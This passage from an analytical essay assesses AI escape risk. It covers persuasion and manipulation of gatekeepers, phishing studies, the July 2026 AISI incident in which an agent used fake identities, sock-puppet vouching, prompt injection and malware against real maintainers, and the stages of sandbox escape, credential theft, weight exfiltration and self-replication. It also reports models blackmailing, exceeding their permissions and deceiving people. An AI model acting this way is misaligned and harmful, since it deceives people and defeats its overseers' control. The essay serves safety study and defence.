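A model's claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to rely on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Ordering a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look more like a by-product of producing many claims than a source of persuasive power, but they did not make the model less persuasive either. In the 2026 comparison with experts, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about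 equally large changes of opinion, and participants could barely tell when their partner's claims were false.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories, and that telling the model to give only accurate information greatly reduces its success. This instruction is a useful safeguard against people who misuse an obedient model, but much less useful against a misaligned model, which may ignore it. Time is a better protection for a gatekeeper, since someone who can take a day to check an AI's claims is in a stronger position than someone in a 14-minute chat.

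The evidence that personalisation makes AI more persuasive has weakened. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than a human opponent without them in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without the facts, GPT-4 did about as well as a human.

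The paper originally concluded that GPT-4 was more persuasive with personal facts than without them. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that conclusion because the difference was not statistically significant once a calculation error was fixed. Without personal facts, GPT-4 did no better than a human, perhaps partly because the researchers had told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage. This kept it from using the volume of information that gave later models their lead. In the much larger 2025 experiments, personalisation added only 0.43 points on average. These results do not rule out a larger effect from deeper knowledge, because an AI could learn far more than six demographic facts from months of working with someone.

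Training for persuasion has a clearer effect, at least on weaker models. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive. It raised a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with the version of GPT-4o released in August 2024. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar to offer much choice. Training that may have had other aims can also change how persuasive a model is. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points.

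Larger models persuade better if their training is otherwise the same, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. If that rate continued, gaining ten more points would take roughly two million times as much computing power. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* reports a similar pattern for short written messages.

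Studies that compare whole models disagree. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports tests where models with greater general capability persuaded people much more often. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026) found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between model families, but it included only three to five studies of each, too few to be conclusive. These results are consistent if training matters more than size, since commercial models differ in both.

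There is little evidence so far that patience makes an AI more persuasive. The slowed AI kept people talking for about six turns, compared with fewer than five for the coached debaters, but persuaded them no better. Velez and colleagues saw no sign that the effect built up over eight weeks. The data do support an advantage from speed. Nobody has tested the case that matters most for a gatekeeper, an AI openly pressing for the same thing every day for months.

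### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to become capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. By contrast, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. The qualification about self-interest is important to them because many experiments only ask people to change a survey answer or give money to charity, which people often do without any persuasion.

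*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of their prediction. Participants answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers, while a chat partner tried to steer them towards an answer the researchers had picked. That answer was wrong for about half of the questions. The partner was either a human, who earned money for succeeding, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

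People working alone got 70% of the questions right. This fell to 62% when a human was trying to mislead them and to 55% when Claude was, so Claude's deception reduced their accuracy by about twice as much. Claude's overall lead over human persuaders was about 13 points at the first question and shrank by roughly one point with each further question. The decline came mostly from the questions on which Claude was arguing for the wrong answer. Participants who stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice less often afterwards, which did not happen with human persuaders. An AI that needs several favours from the same gatekeeper may therefore find later ones much harder to get if the gatekeeper catches it in one lie.

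In the experiment, an AI got people to act against their interest more often than motivated humans did, but those humans were ordinary survey workers. The participants also lost only a little money, because they believed something false, and none of them knowingly gave up anything important. The comparison with canvassers used trained humans, as Narayanan and Kapoor had asked, but it measured charitable giving, which they had already discounted. No experiment yet combines skilled persuaders with a serious loss for the person being persuaded, so the prediction has not failed. But it looks weaker than it did in 2025, because AI has beaten skilled persuaders at changing opinions and raising money.

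Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about forecasting events such as elections, where it has been tested more directly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from about 20 points in spring 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore still holds against a team of professionals, but only just. AI systems also took the top two places in the 2026 Metaculus Cup, which was open to both people and machines, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026).

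Persuasion may be more likely than forecasting to have a ceiling, because success depends on the listener as well as the persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues noted in 2025 that, according to some theories of communication, there are hard limits on how far anyone can persuade people. They also estimated that an AI combining the best model, instructions and training from their experiments would move opinions by 15.9 points. The newer models in the 2026 comparison moved them by about 13. These figures show nothing like the rapid gains AI has made in forecasting, but they don't prove that progress has stalled, because the experiments used different issues and the newer models had no special training for persuasion.

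The evidence so far supports a modest version of Altman's view. In text, current AI persuades strangers better than professional canvassers and champion debaters do, and it shifts opinions about 50% more than the debaters. Whether that is "well beyond" the best humans, as superhuman persuasion requires, is partly subjective. Containment depends on whether an AI can persuade its particular gatekeeper, which comparisons with human persuaders don't measure. An AI could outperform every human persuader and still fail against a gatekeeper no human could persuade, while average skill could be enough against a gatekeeper who was never especially careful.

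### How developers treat the risk

Developers disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the severe risks they test for before releasing a model. OpenAI made it one of four risk categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023, then removed it in April 2025. The company said it would address persuasion through its usage rules, such as restrictions on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse.

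A few months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. This is the level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold "exploratory" in March 2026. Its tests compare people who talk to an AI with people who do not, and measure how often the AI tries to manipulate and how well it succeeds.

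Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, keeps the threshold for harmful manipulation. It lists that threshold under misuse, which covers people using a model to do harm. The section on misalignment has a separate level for stealth and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances). An AI that manipulated its developer's staff without a human directing it would therefore not clearly fall under the manipulation threshold.

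## Getting a person to break a rule: deception, attachment and many targets

The people in the persuasion experiments broke no rule by changing their minds. But a gatekeeper at an AI company has usually heard that the system might try to manipulate people, has had some training in what to refuse, and will have to answer for anything that goes wrong. The gatekeeper also knows that the AI is asking for something forbidden. They can come to see the request more favorably and still refuse it, because they could lose their job for breaking the rule.

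How well rules and training protect people depends on the circumstances. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published an experiment in which a stranger telephoned 22 hospital nurses, claimed to be a doctor, and told them to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug. The label listed a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, and hospital rules forbade taking such orders by telephone. Twenty-one of the nurses set out to give the drug before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the same situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would have refused. People's confidence that they would refuse was a poor guide to what people did, as it was in the AI-box games.

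Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tried a variant in 1977. They used an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and let the nurses talk to colleagues. Only two of the 18 nurses prepared to give it. The two experiments were small and differed in several ways, but they suggest that gatekeepers are much safer when they understand a request and can check with someone else before acting.

### What makes the task easier

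The gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's game always knew which player was the AI, but Hofling's nurses had no reason to doubt that the caller was a doctor. An AI that can send email might pose as an administrator's manager, and a warning about manipulative AI does little good if the message seems to come from a colleague.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) separates deception from two other ways an AI could influence a company's staff. One is persuasion, by good arguments or by exploiting emotions and biases. The other is changing what a person stands to gain or lose, through bribes or blackmail. An AI that has read an employee's messages may know a secret it could use for blackmail, and it would not need to change any of the employee's opinions to do so.

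An attacker can also choose whom to approach. Researchers assign people to a persuader at random and report the average effect, but an AI inside a company can look for the one administrator who is overworked, resentful or new. If 99 of 100 employees each have a 0.1% chance of giving in to a message and the other has a 50% chance, the average is about 0.6%. That sounds safe, but an AI that can identify the most susceptible employee has a 50% chance of succeeding with a single message.

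Long acquaintance may also help an AI persuade someone to break a rule, although nobody has tested this on gatekeepers. Dassanayake and colleagues imagine an AI that does useful work on a safety team for months, then asks for wider access to speed the work up. When someone hesitates, it points to its record. Eventually it asks for its own weights, on the pretext of checking them for security flaws. Few people would agree to that on the first day, but each request seems only slightly bigger than the last.

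The favours can come from different people. One engineer might approve a software package, another might grant permission to read a folder, and a third might allow traffic to one more web address. Together, these permissions could be enough for an AI to escape, even though none of the engineers would have agreed to release it.

Dassanayake and colleagues conclude that manipulation would probably succeed against AI companies without specific defences against it. They give better reasons to expect that an AI would attempt manipulation than that it would succeed. They cite Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of simulated scenarios where it faced replacement. That is evidence of what the model will try, but no real engineer had to decide whether to give in. They base their expectation of success partly on the kind of persuasion experiment that is least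 informative about a gatekeeper.

### Evidence from phishing

Phishing experiments provide better evidence because they measure what people do. Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to click a link, open a file or reveal a password. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Fredrik Heiding and colleagues had an AI search the web for information about each recipient and write a personal email. The study divided 101 participants into four groups. The AI's emails got 54% of recipients to click, the same as emails by human experts, while ordinary spam got 12%. In a 2023 experiment by Heiding and other colleagues, GPT-4's emails got 30% to 44% of recipients to click and emails carefully written by people got 69% to 79%, so the AI seems to have caught up quickly. But the 2024 study had only about 25 people in each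 group, so the true click rate for the AI's emails could easily be 20 points above or below 54%.

In a much larger study, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a San Diego hospital system over eight months. Trained employees were only 1.7 percentage points less likely to fall for an email than untrained ones. The pretext mattered far more, as under 2% clicked on a link about updating their email password but about 31% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. By the end, more than half of the employees had clicked at least once. People wrote these emails, and an AI could presumably find the more effective pretexts by trial and error.

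These percentages do not apply to someone deciding whether to open a network to an AI. Employees click on links all day and hardly any are dangerous, whereas a request to remove a barrier is rare and should attract attention. The percentages are still relevant because an AI with a stolen administrator password may not need to make that request. It can log in and change the network rules itself, without the administrator knowingly breaking a rule.

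Google DeepMind ran an early test of AI models on such acts. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Mary Phuong and colleagues (2024) asked paid volunteers to chat with Gemini models, some of which were secretly trying to get them to click a link or run code. Dassanayake and colleagues note that persuasion and deception were the most advanced of the dangerous abilities evaluated. The models are now several generations old, and the tests are of interest mainly because they measured behaviour when most researchers were still measuring opinions. As in the later experiments with donations and petitions, the participants had no rule to follow.

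### The AISI incident of July 2026

In July 2026 an AI agent tried several of these methods on real people without anyone asking it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must break into to find a protected piece of data. The comparison included 122 runs with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

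AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to break out of anything. In contrast, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which models had internet access by mistake. AISI had also switched off the cyber classifiers, which are filters that developers use to block hacking. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it did not think a model with alignment training would need to be told. In some runs, it also gave them the wrong instructions, which implied that no permitted solution existed. The wrong instructions do not fully explain what happened, since agents sometimes went beyond what was permitted even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

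In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then noticed that a machine on the test network was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share and edit code, and searched there for projects that might be connected to the test. It chose one whose developer had no connection to AISI. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the developer's email address used a domain that the agent had already seen in the test network's records. The agent concluded that if it could get malicious code into the project, its target machine would download it.

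The gatekeepers were therefore the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. The agent used the anonymity network Tor to get round restrictions and open a GitHub account, then submitted a change that it presented as a crash fix but that contained hidden malware. It emailed both maintainers under invented names. It also posted a fake bug report containing instructions for any AI coding assistant that read it, a technique called prompt injection.

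Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, noticed the malware and warned the maintainers in the public discussion. The agent rewrote the code to look harmless and said the malicious part was left over from private testing. Then it created a second account to vouch for the first. In *Incident Report*, Willison (2026) quotes a summary of the model's reasoning, in which it planned to post the second account's comment a few minutes later so that it "reads as independent feedback". The first account then thanked the second for its independent verification.

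This nearly worked on Demir, who did not know he was arguing with an AI. He told Reuters that he had begun to doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code in his own sandbox, with help from another copy of Claude, and confirmed that it was malicious. A maintainer refused the change and closed the request. AISI has found no evidence of harm to anyone.

AISI discovered the attack separately on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, and shut down all the runs within about an hour. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that agents in separate runs found one another through GitHub and began sharing accounts and advice. An agent that starts a new run with a working false identity doesn't have to build one, which is the slowest part of the deception.

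AISI said that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. The agent was trying to get a piece of test data and showed no sign of seeking its own freedom, and the people it approached were outside developers with no reason to expect an AI attack. The incident is therefore strong evidence that a current model will deceive people to get past a barrier, but much weaker evidence about how AI company staff would respond. The attack also failed partly because Demir, a bystander with no authority over the project, could read the conversation, whereas Yudkowsky's rules made the gatekeeper decide alone.

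### The October investigations

AISI and Anthropic published separate follow-ups on 23 October 2026. The model had described the maintainer in its reasoning as a character in the exercise, and both follow-ups had to address this obvious excuse. If the model really believed that, it had made a factual mistake and might have behaved well had it known the maintainer was real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, the software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary to save room. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let Mythos 5 carry on in a simulation. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. Yet with only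 about four additions, it said more often than not, when asked directly, that attacking would be harmful and out of bounds.

They also tried adding a section that told the model not to attack. It still attacked in three of 25 samples, which is alarming given an explicit order, but the order worked far better than the facts about the target had.

The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, it inferred that an AI must be running the project because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and all of them favoured the conclusion that let the attack go ahead, whereas honest confusion should have produced some mistakes in the other direction. They call this pattern "motivated reasoning"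 and think the motive was probably to finish the task, but they didn't have the information about Mythos 5's training needed to confirm it.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time when restarted from early points in the run. This fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might get hurt. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when edits made clear that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that this is a kind of momentum. That might explain why AISI's additions had no effect, since AISI made them when the model was already about to submit the code. But timing may not be the whole explanation, because Anthropic changed the model's reasoning, while AISI changed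 the model's notes.

These results undermine two precautions. Asking a model whether a plan would hurt anyone does not reveal whether it will carry the plan out, and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may find a sincere-looking explanation of why the target is not a real person. Anthropic said that the safeguards on its public model Fable 5 would have flagged the behaviour immediately if AISI had left them on. AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

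Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four tried in 1% or fewer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra, too, created fake identities to deceive developers.

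Newer Anthropic models were among the best behaved, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 voiced this suspicion in only 2% of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real. Astra's attacks are also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was getting back were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt.

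### Attachment

A person may also break a rule for an AI because they have come to care about it, even if it has not argued for anything. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, was testing the company's chatbot LaMDA for discriminatory language when he became convinced that it was sentient. In 2022 he invited a lawyer to represent it and published conversations in which it described a fear of being turned off. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and later dismissed him.

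Lemoine was an employee with access, training and a lot to lose, and he broke a rule on behalf of a system far weaker than current ones. LaMDA had no known plan to recruit him. But he was one of many people who had talked to it, Google's reviewers rejected his evidence, and he released a transcript. Handing over model weights would be a large step beyond that. He also acted in public, which made it easy for Google to respond. A sympathiser who kept quiet would be harder to find, and Dassanayake and colleagues point out that such a person could be acting entirely in good faith.

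User attachment showed on a larger scale in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested, some describing the old model as a friend or partner, and within days the company brought it back for paying customers. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, despite more protests, after saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

The first episode shows that users' attachment can help reverse a decision to switch a model off. There is no sign that GPT-4o organised the protests, and the users had no power over its weights or servers. Some simply preferred its style or had built their work around it. OpenAI was also making a commercial choice about a product it did not consider dangerous, and the second withdrawal went ahead. The case is therefore more relevant to premise 4, about whether people could restore control, than to guarding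 a sandbox. A company trying to shut down a dangerous system might face customers who want it kept running.

### Many targets and the first report

An AI that fails with one person can try another. Suppose each member of an organisation's staff has a 1% chance of giving in, independently of the others. If the AI approaches 100 of them, the chance that all refuse is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one gives in is about 63%.

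This calculation assumes that the AI can keep asking. Suppose instead that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance of being reported, and that either outcome ends the campaign. The remaining 89% of the time, the person refuses and nobody reports it. The chance that success comes before a report is then 0.01/0.11, or about 9%. The campaign lasts about nine attempts on average, so having more than a few dozen people to approach makes almost no difference.

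The table gives the result for other reporting rates, still with 100 targets and a 1% chance of success with each.

| Chance that an attempt leads to a report | Chance that a target gives in before any report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 20% | 5% |

At the higher rates in the table, doubling the rate of reporting protects an organisation about as well as making every employee half as likely to give in. It is probably also easier, given how little the training in San Diego did. A 20% reporting rate is plausible for suspicious email, since Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that about 20% of people in phishing exercises reported the message. The calculation also shows that refusing is not enough, because an employee who turns the AI down without reporting it leaves it free to try the next person.

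A report helps this much only if someone acts on it at once. If the AI got five more attempts after the first report, its overall chance of success would rise from 9% to nearly 14%. In the AISI incident, Demir's public warning did not stop the agent. He had no way of knowing that a British government institute was running the account, and the agent used the time to attack his credibility.

The targets may also not be independent. Colleagues share the same training, managers and software, so whether a pretext fools one of them may well predict whether it fools the others. If a pretext had a 1% chance of working on the whole staff and a 99% chance of working on nobody, trying it on a hundred employees would be no more likely to succeed than trying it on one.

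Most importantly, a capable AI would try to make each person more likely to comply and less likely to report it. A request to be let out is easy to recognise and report, but a request to add one website to an approved list is neither alarming nor clearly worth reporting. If such a request succeeded 5% of the time and led to a report 1% of the time, an AI with 100 targets would have an 83% chance of succeeding before anyone reported it. People who are fond of the AI would also be less likely to report it. An organisation can rely less on individual reports by having someone outside the conversation read all of the AI's requests together, since a pattern of small favours is easier to see across a hundred inboxes than in one.

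## What an AI would have to do to escape by technical means

An AI that can break through its barriers by technical means doesn't have to persuade or deceive anyone. To run independently of its developer, it would have to leave its sandbox, then reach the internet, gain credentials, obtain its own weights, find computers and money to run them, and keep running while people tried to remove it. Failure at any stage can stop the attempt, although an AI that nobody has noticed can try again.

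Researchers have tested most of these stages separately, usually by telling a model to attempt one. These tests measure what models can do, but they give little evidence of what models would do without instructions.

### Leaving the sandbox

Many agents run in containers, which are sandboxes that share the core of the host machine's operating system. An agent can escape if the operators misconfigured the container or if the software has a flaw. A virtual machine, which imitates a separate computer, is harder to escape because it shares less with its host.

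Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) measured how well models escape from containers in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*. They built 18 tasks, each using a container with a known type of weakness, and ran the containers inside virtual machines so that an agent that escaped would still be confined. They told the agent to get out and read a file, but not which weakness to look for. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about half of their attempts. These models did well on tasks that would take a security professional less than half an hour, succeeded 40% of the time on tasks of medium difficulty, and never solved the hardest ones. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

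Two months later, the test was too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model escaped at least once in every task, but it could process up to 40 times as much text per attempt as the earlier models. In all 14 of its failed attempts, it crashed its own sandbox. Outside a test, a crash would cut the agent off and probably lead someone to investigate.

These results apply to sandboxes with known holes and nobody watching. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that when outside testers gave the model a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software, it found no new way out. The tests in spring 2026 therefore showed models escaping through mistakes and missing updates, which operators can fix. Those fixes may no longer be enough, because Mythos Preview had already discovered previously unknown flaws in major operating systems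 and web browsers. Its results in the outside tests were also still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. In July, an OpenAI agent took over the virtual machine hosting its sandbox.

Operators also make mistakes without knowing it. While developing their test, Marchand and colleagues discovered that models had found four ways out that nobody had planted, including default login details left in the virtual machine. These researchers were specialists building a sandbox to study escapes.

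### Reaching the internet

An agent outside its sandbox may still be on a network that blocks most outgoing traffic. To reach the internet, it has to find a permitted connection it can misuse or take over a machine with wider access. Some operators remove this step by giving the agent internet access, as AISI did in its July tests.

Anthropic's best-known test of Mythos Preview covered these first two stages. The company gave an early version of the model a secured computer that could reach only a few approved services. A simulated user told the model to escape and find a way to message the researcher in charge. The model worked out a moderately sophisticated series of steps that gave it broad internet access, and the researcher received an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model also posted details of its method on several websites that were hard to find but open to the public,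 apparently to demonstrate its success.

The model was following instructions when it escaped, so the escape is evidence of its ability. Its behaviour is better judged by the publication, which created a new risk that the task did not call for. Publishing was also a strange choice for an AI trying to get away, because it publicised the flaw that Anthropic would need to fix. Anthropic describes the publication as reckless and thinks that such incidents came from attempts to complete a task by unwanted means, not from a hidden goal.

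The model had become able to act on the internet from a computer that Anthropic could switch off. It did not reach its own weights, which were on a separate system with additional security, and it did not show that it could get into that system or any other internal service.

A Chinese team saw an agent reach outside its sandbox without being told to. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the developers of an agent model called ROME, describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from their training servers. The traffic included probes of the internal network and activity typical of cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing calculations. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. When the violations recurred, they compared the times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which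 the agent was running code.

The agent used some of the chips meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. In one episode, it also opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone there get in past the firewall. Neither action was part of its instructions or needed to complete its tasks. The developers attribute this behaviour to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward.

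This case is better evidence of unprompted behaviour than the Mythos Preview test, but it is unclear what the agent was trying to achieve. The developers' account omits how much it mined, where the proceeds went, and who controlled the computer at the other end of the connection. A model that tries huge numbers of actions in training may occasionally start a mining program without any lasting interest in money. Still, the case shows that an agent can cross its boundary and take resources during training, before anyone has finished testing it for release.

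### Gaining credentials

Early versions of Mythos Preview looked for credentials on their own initiative during internal use. In several cases they obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including those for messaging services, stored source code and Anthropic's own AI service. Sometimes the model continued after the surrounding software had warned it not to bypass an obstacle. Anthropic reports no misbehaviour this severe in the final version.

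These incidents show that a model can find credentials left within its reach. Whether those credentials help it escape depends on what they give it access to. A key to a messaging service could help an agent impersonate an employee, but it would not give access to the model weights unless the developer had been careless.

When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it began requiring a second person's approval for access to model weights. The employee requesting access must also use a physical security key and give a reason, and the access is temporary. An AI that had taken over one employee's account would still have to deceive a second person into approving the request.

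The same security standard was not designed to stop what Anthropic called sophisticated insiders, people who have continuing access to the systems that handle weights or can request temporary access. An agent that helps maintain those systems would be in a similar position. The standard was written before companies used agents as widely as they do now, so it is a poor guide to current protection, but it identifies the type of access that would make the next stage much easier.

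### Obtaining the weights

To copy itself out, an AI has to gain access to the machines that store its weights, read the files, and send them elsewhere. None of the tests described here shows a model doing this with the weights of a closed commercial system.

Some models have tried to escape when given an apparent opportunity. In a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus attempted to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials after being trained on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, it did so in about 0.5% of trials. The researchers had supplied both the motive and an easy way to act on it, so the experiment did not test whether the model could get past real security.

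The size of the weights is an obstacle. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the connection out of the data centre carries 10 megabytes per second, copying them takes about 2.3 days. If staff notice and cut the connection after one day, only about 43% of the weights will have been copied, too little for the AI to run properly. At 1 gigabyte per second, the same copy would take 33 minutes.

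In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Greenblatt proposed that developers limit the data that can leave the machines running a model, so that even an intruder in full control of those machines could not get the weights out quickly. He gave the idea about a 25% chance of cheaply preventing theft by anyone who did not physically enter the building, and a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defence. Anthropic introduced a preliminary version of these limits in 2025.

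But the same connection carries answers to customers. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Roy Rinberg and colleagues estimate very roughly that OpenAI sends out 1 terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size. A limit just high enough for customers would therefore let the whole model out in about a day. The example's limit of 10 megabytes per second, or 0.86 terabytes a day, is realistic by their estimate. They propose compressing the text before sending it. Compression shrinks text much more than it shrinks weights, so the developer could then lower the limit, and copying the weights would take five to ten days.

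Copying the weights without being noticed would take even longer. If the AI used the entire connection, customers would stop getting answers and somebody would investigate. If it used only 1% of the connection in the example, copying would take 231 days. Redwood Research also suggests regularly rearranging the weights in ways that leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so that pieces copied on different days would not fit together.

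All this gives people time but doesn't guarantee that they will use it. Air, Volkov and colleagues, whose replication experiment is described below, cite a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intrusion, more than four times as long as the copying takes in the example. An AI company with an alarm on one critical connection should be much faster. An AI might also gain the authority to raise the limit, find a copy of the weights on a less protected system, or get a person to carry them out on a drive. It could shorten the transfer by storing the weights less precisely, though this would make it somewhat less capable.

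### Finding computers and money

A copy of the weights does nothing until it runs on suitable hardware. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 2-terabyte model would need 25 H100s just to hold its weights. Renting them would cost roughly $1,500 to $2,400 a day at the prices Air and colleagues give. The AI would have to earn or steal the money, or take over machines that somebody else was paying for.

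Early claims that AI could already replicate itself came from tests that removed most of these difficulties. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai told agents built on two freely available models to make working copies of themselves. The agent based on Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in 50% of trials and the one based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in 90%. The follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), argued that its main advance was testing the whole task from start to finish, whereas earlier evaluations had tested separate skills. A smaller Qwen model succeeded 70% of the time.

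The usual objection is that the agents had direct access to their own weights and to the place where the copy would run. Copying a folder and starting a program is routine work for a system administrator, and a short script could do it. The models had to solve some practical problems, but they did not have to steal or pay for anything. The term "red line" suggests a danger that these tests could not measure, because anyone could already download and run the same models, so an extra copy gave the AI nothing that the public did not have.

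AISI's test suite, RepliBench, covers more of the stages but tests each one separately. Its tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks results on 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. The tasks are simplified, and AISI thought models at that time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

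In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research gave AI agents a single instruction to hack a named server and set up a working AI model on it. The openly available Qwen models copied their own weights to the server. The Claude and GPT models could not access their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

| Model | Attempts without a refusal | Working copies |
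|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 48 | 16 (33%) |

The table leaves out attempts that the model refused, including more than half of GPT-5.4's. This is reasonable for measuring ability, since an AI that had decided to escape would not refuse its own plan.

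Claude Opus 4 hacked the target and gained full control of it in all 36 attempts, but it usually failed to transfer the weights or get the copied model running. Newer Claude models have therefore improved mostly at moving large files and setting up software. Developers want their models to be good at this work, so they are unlikely to limit these abilities.

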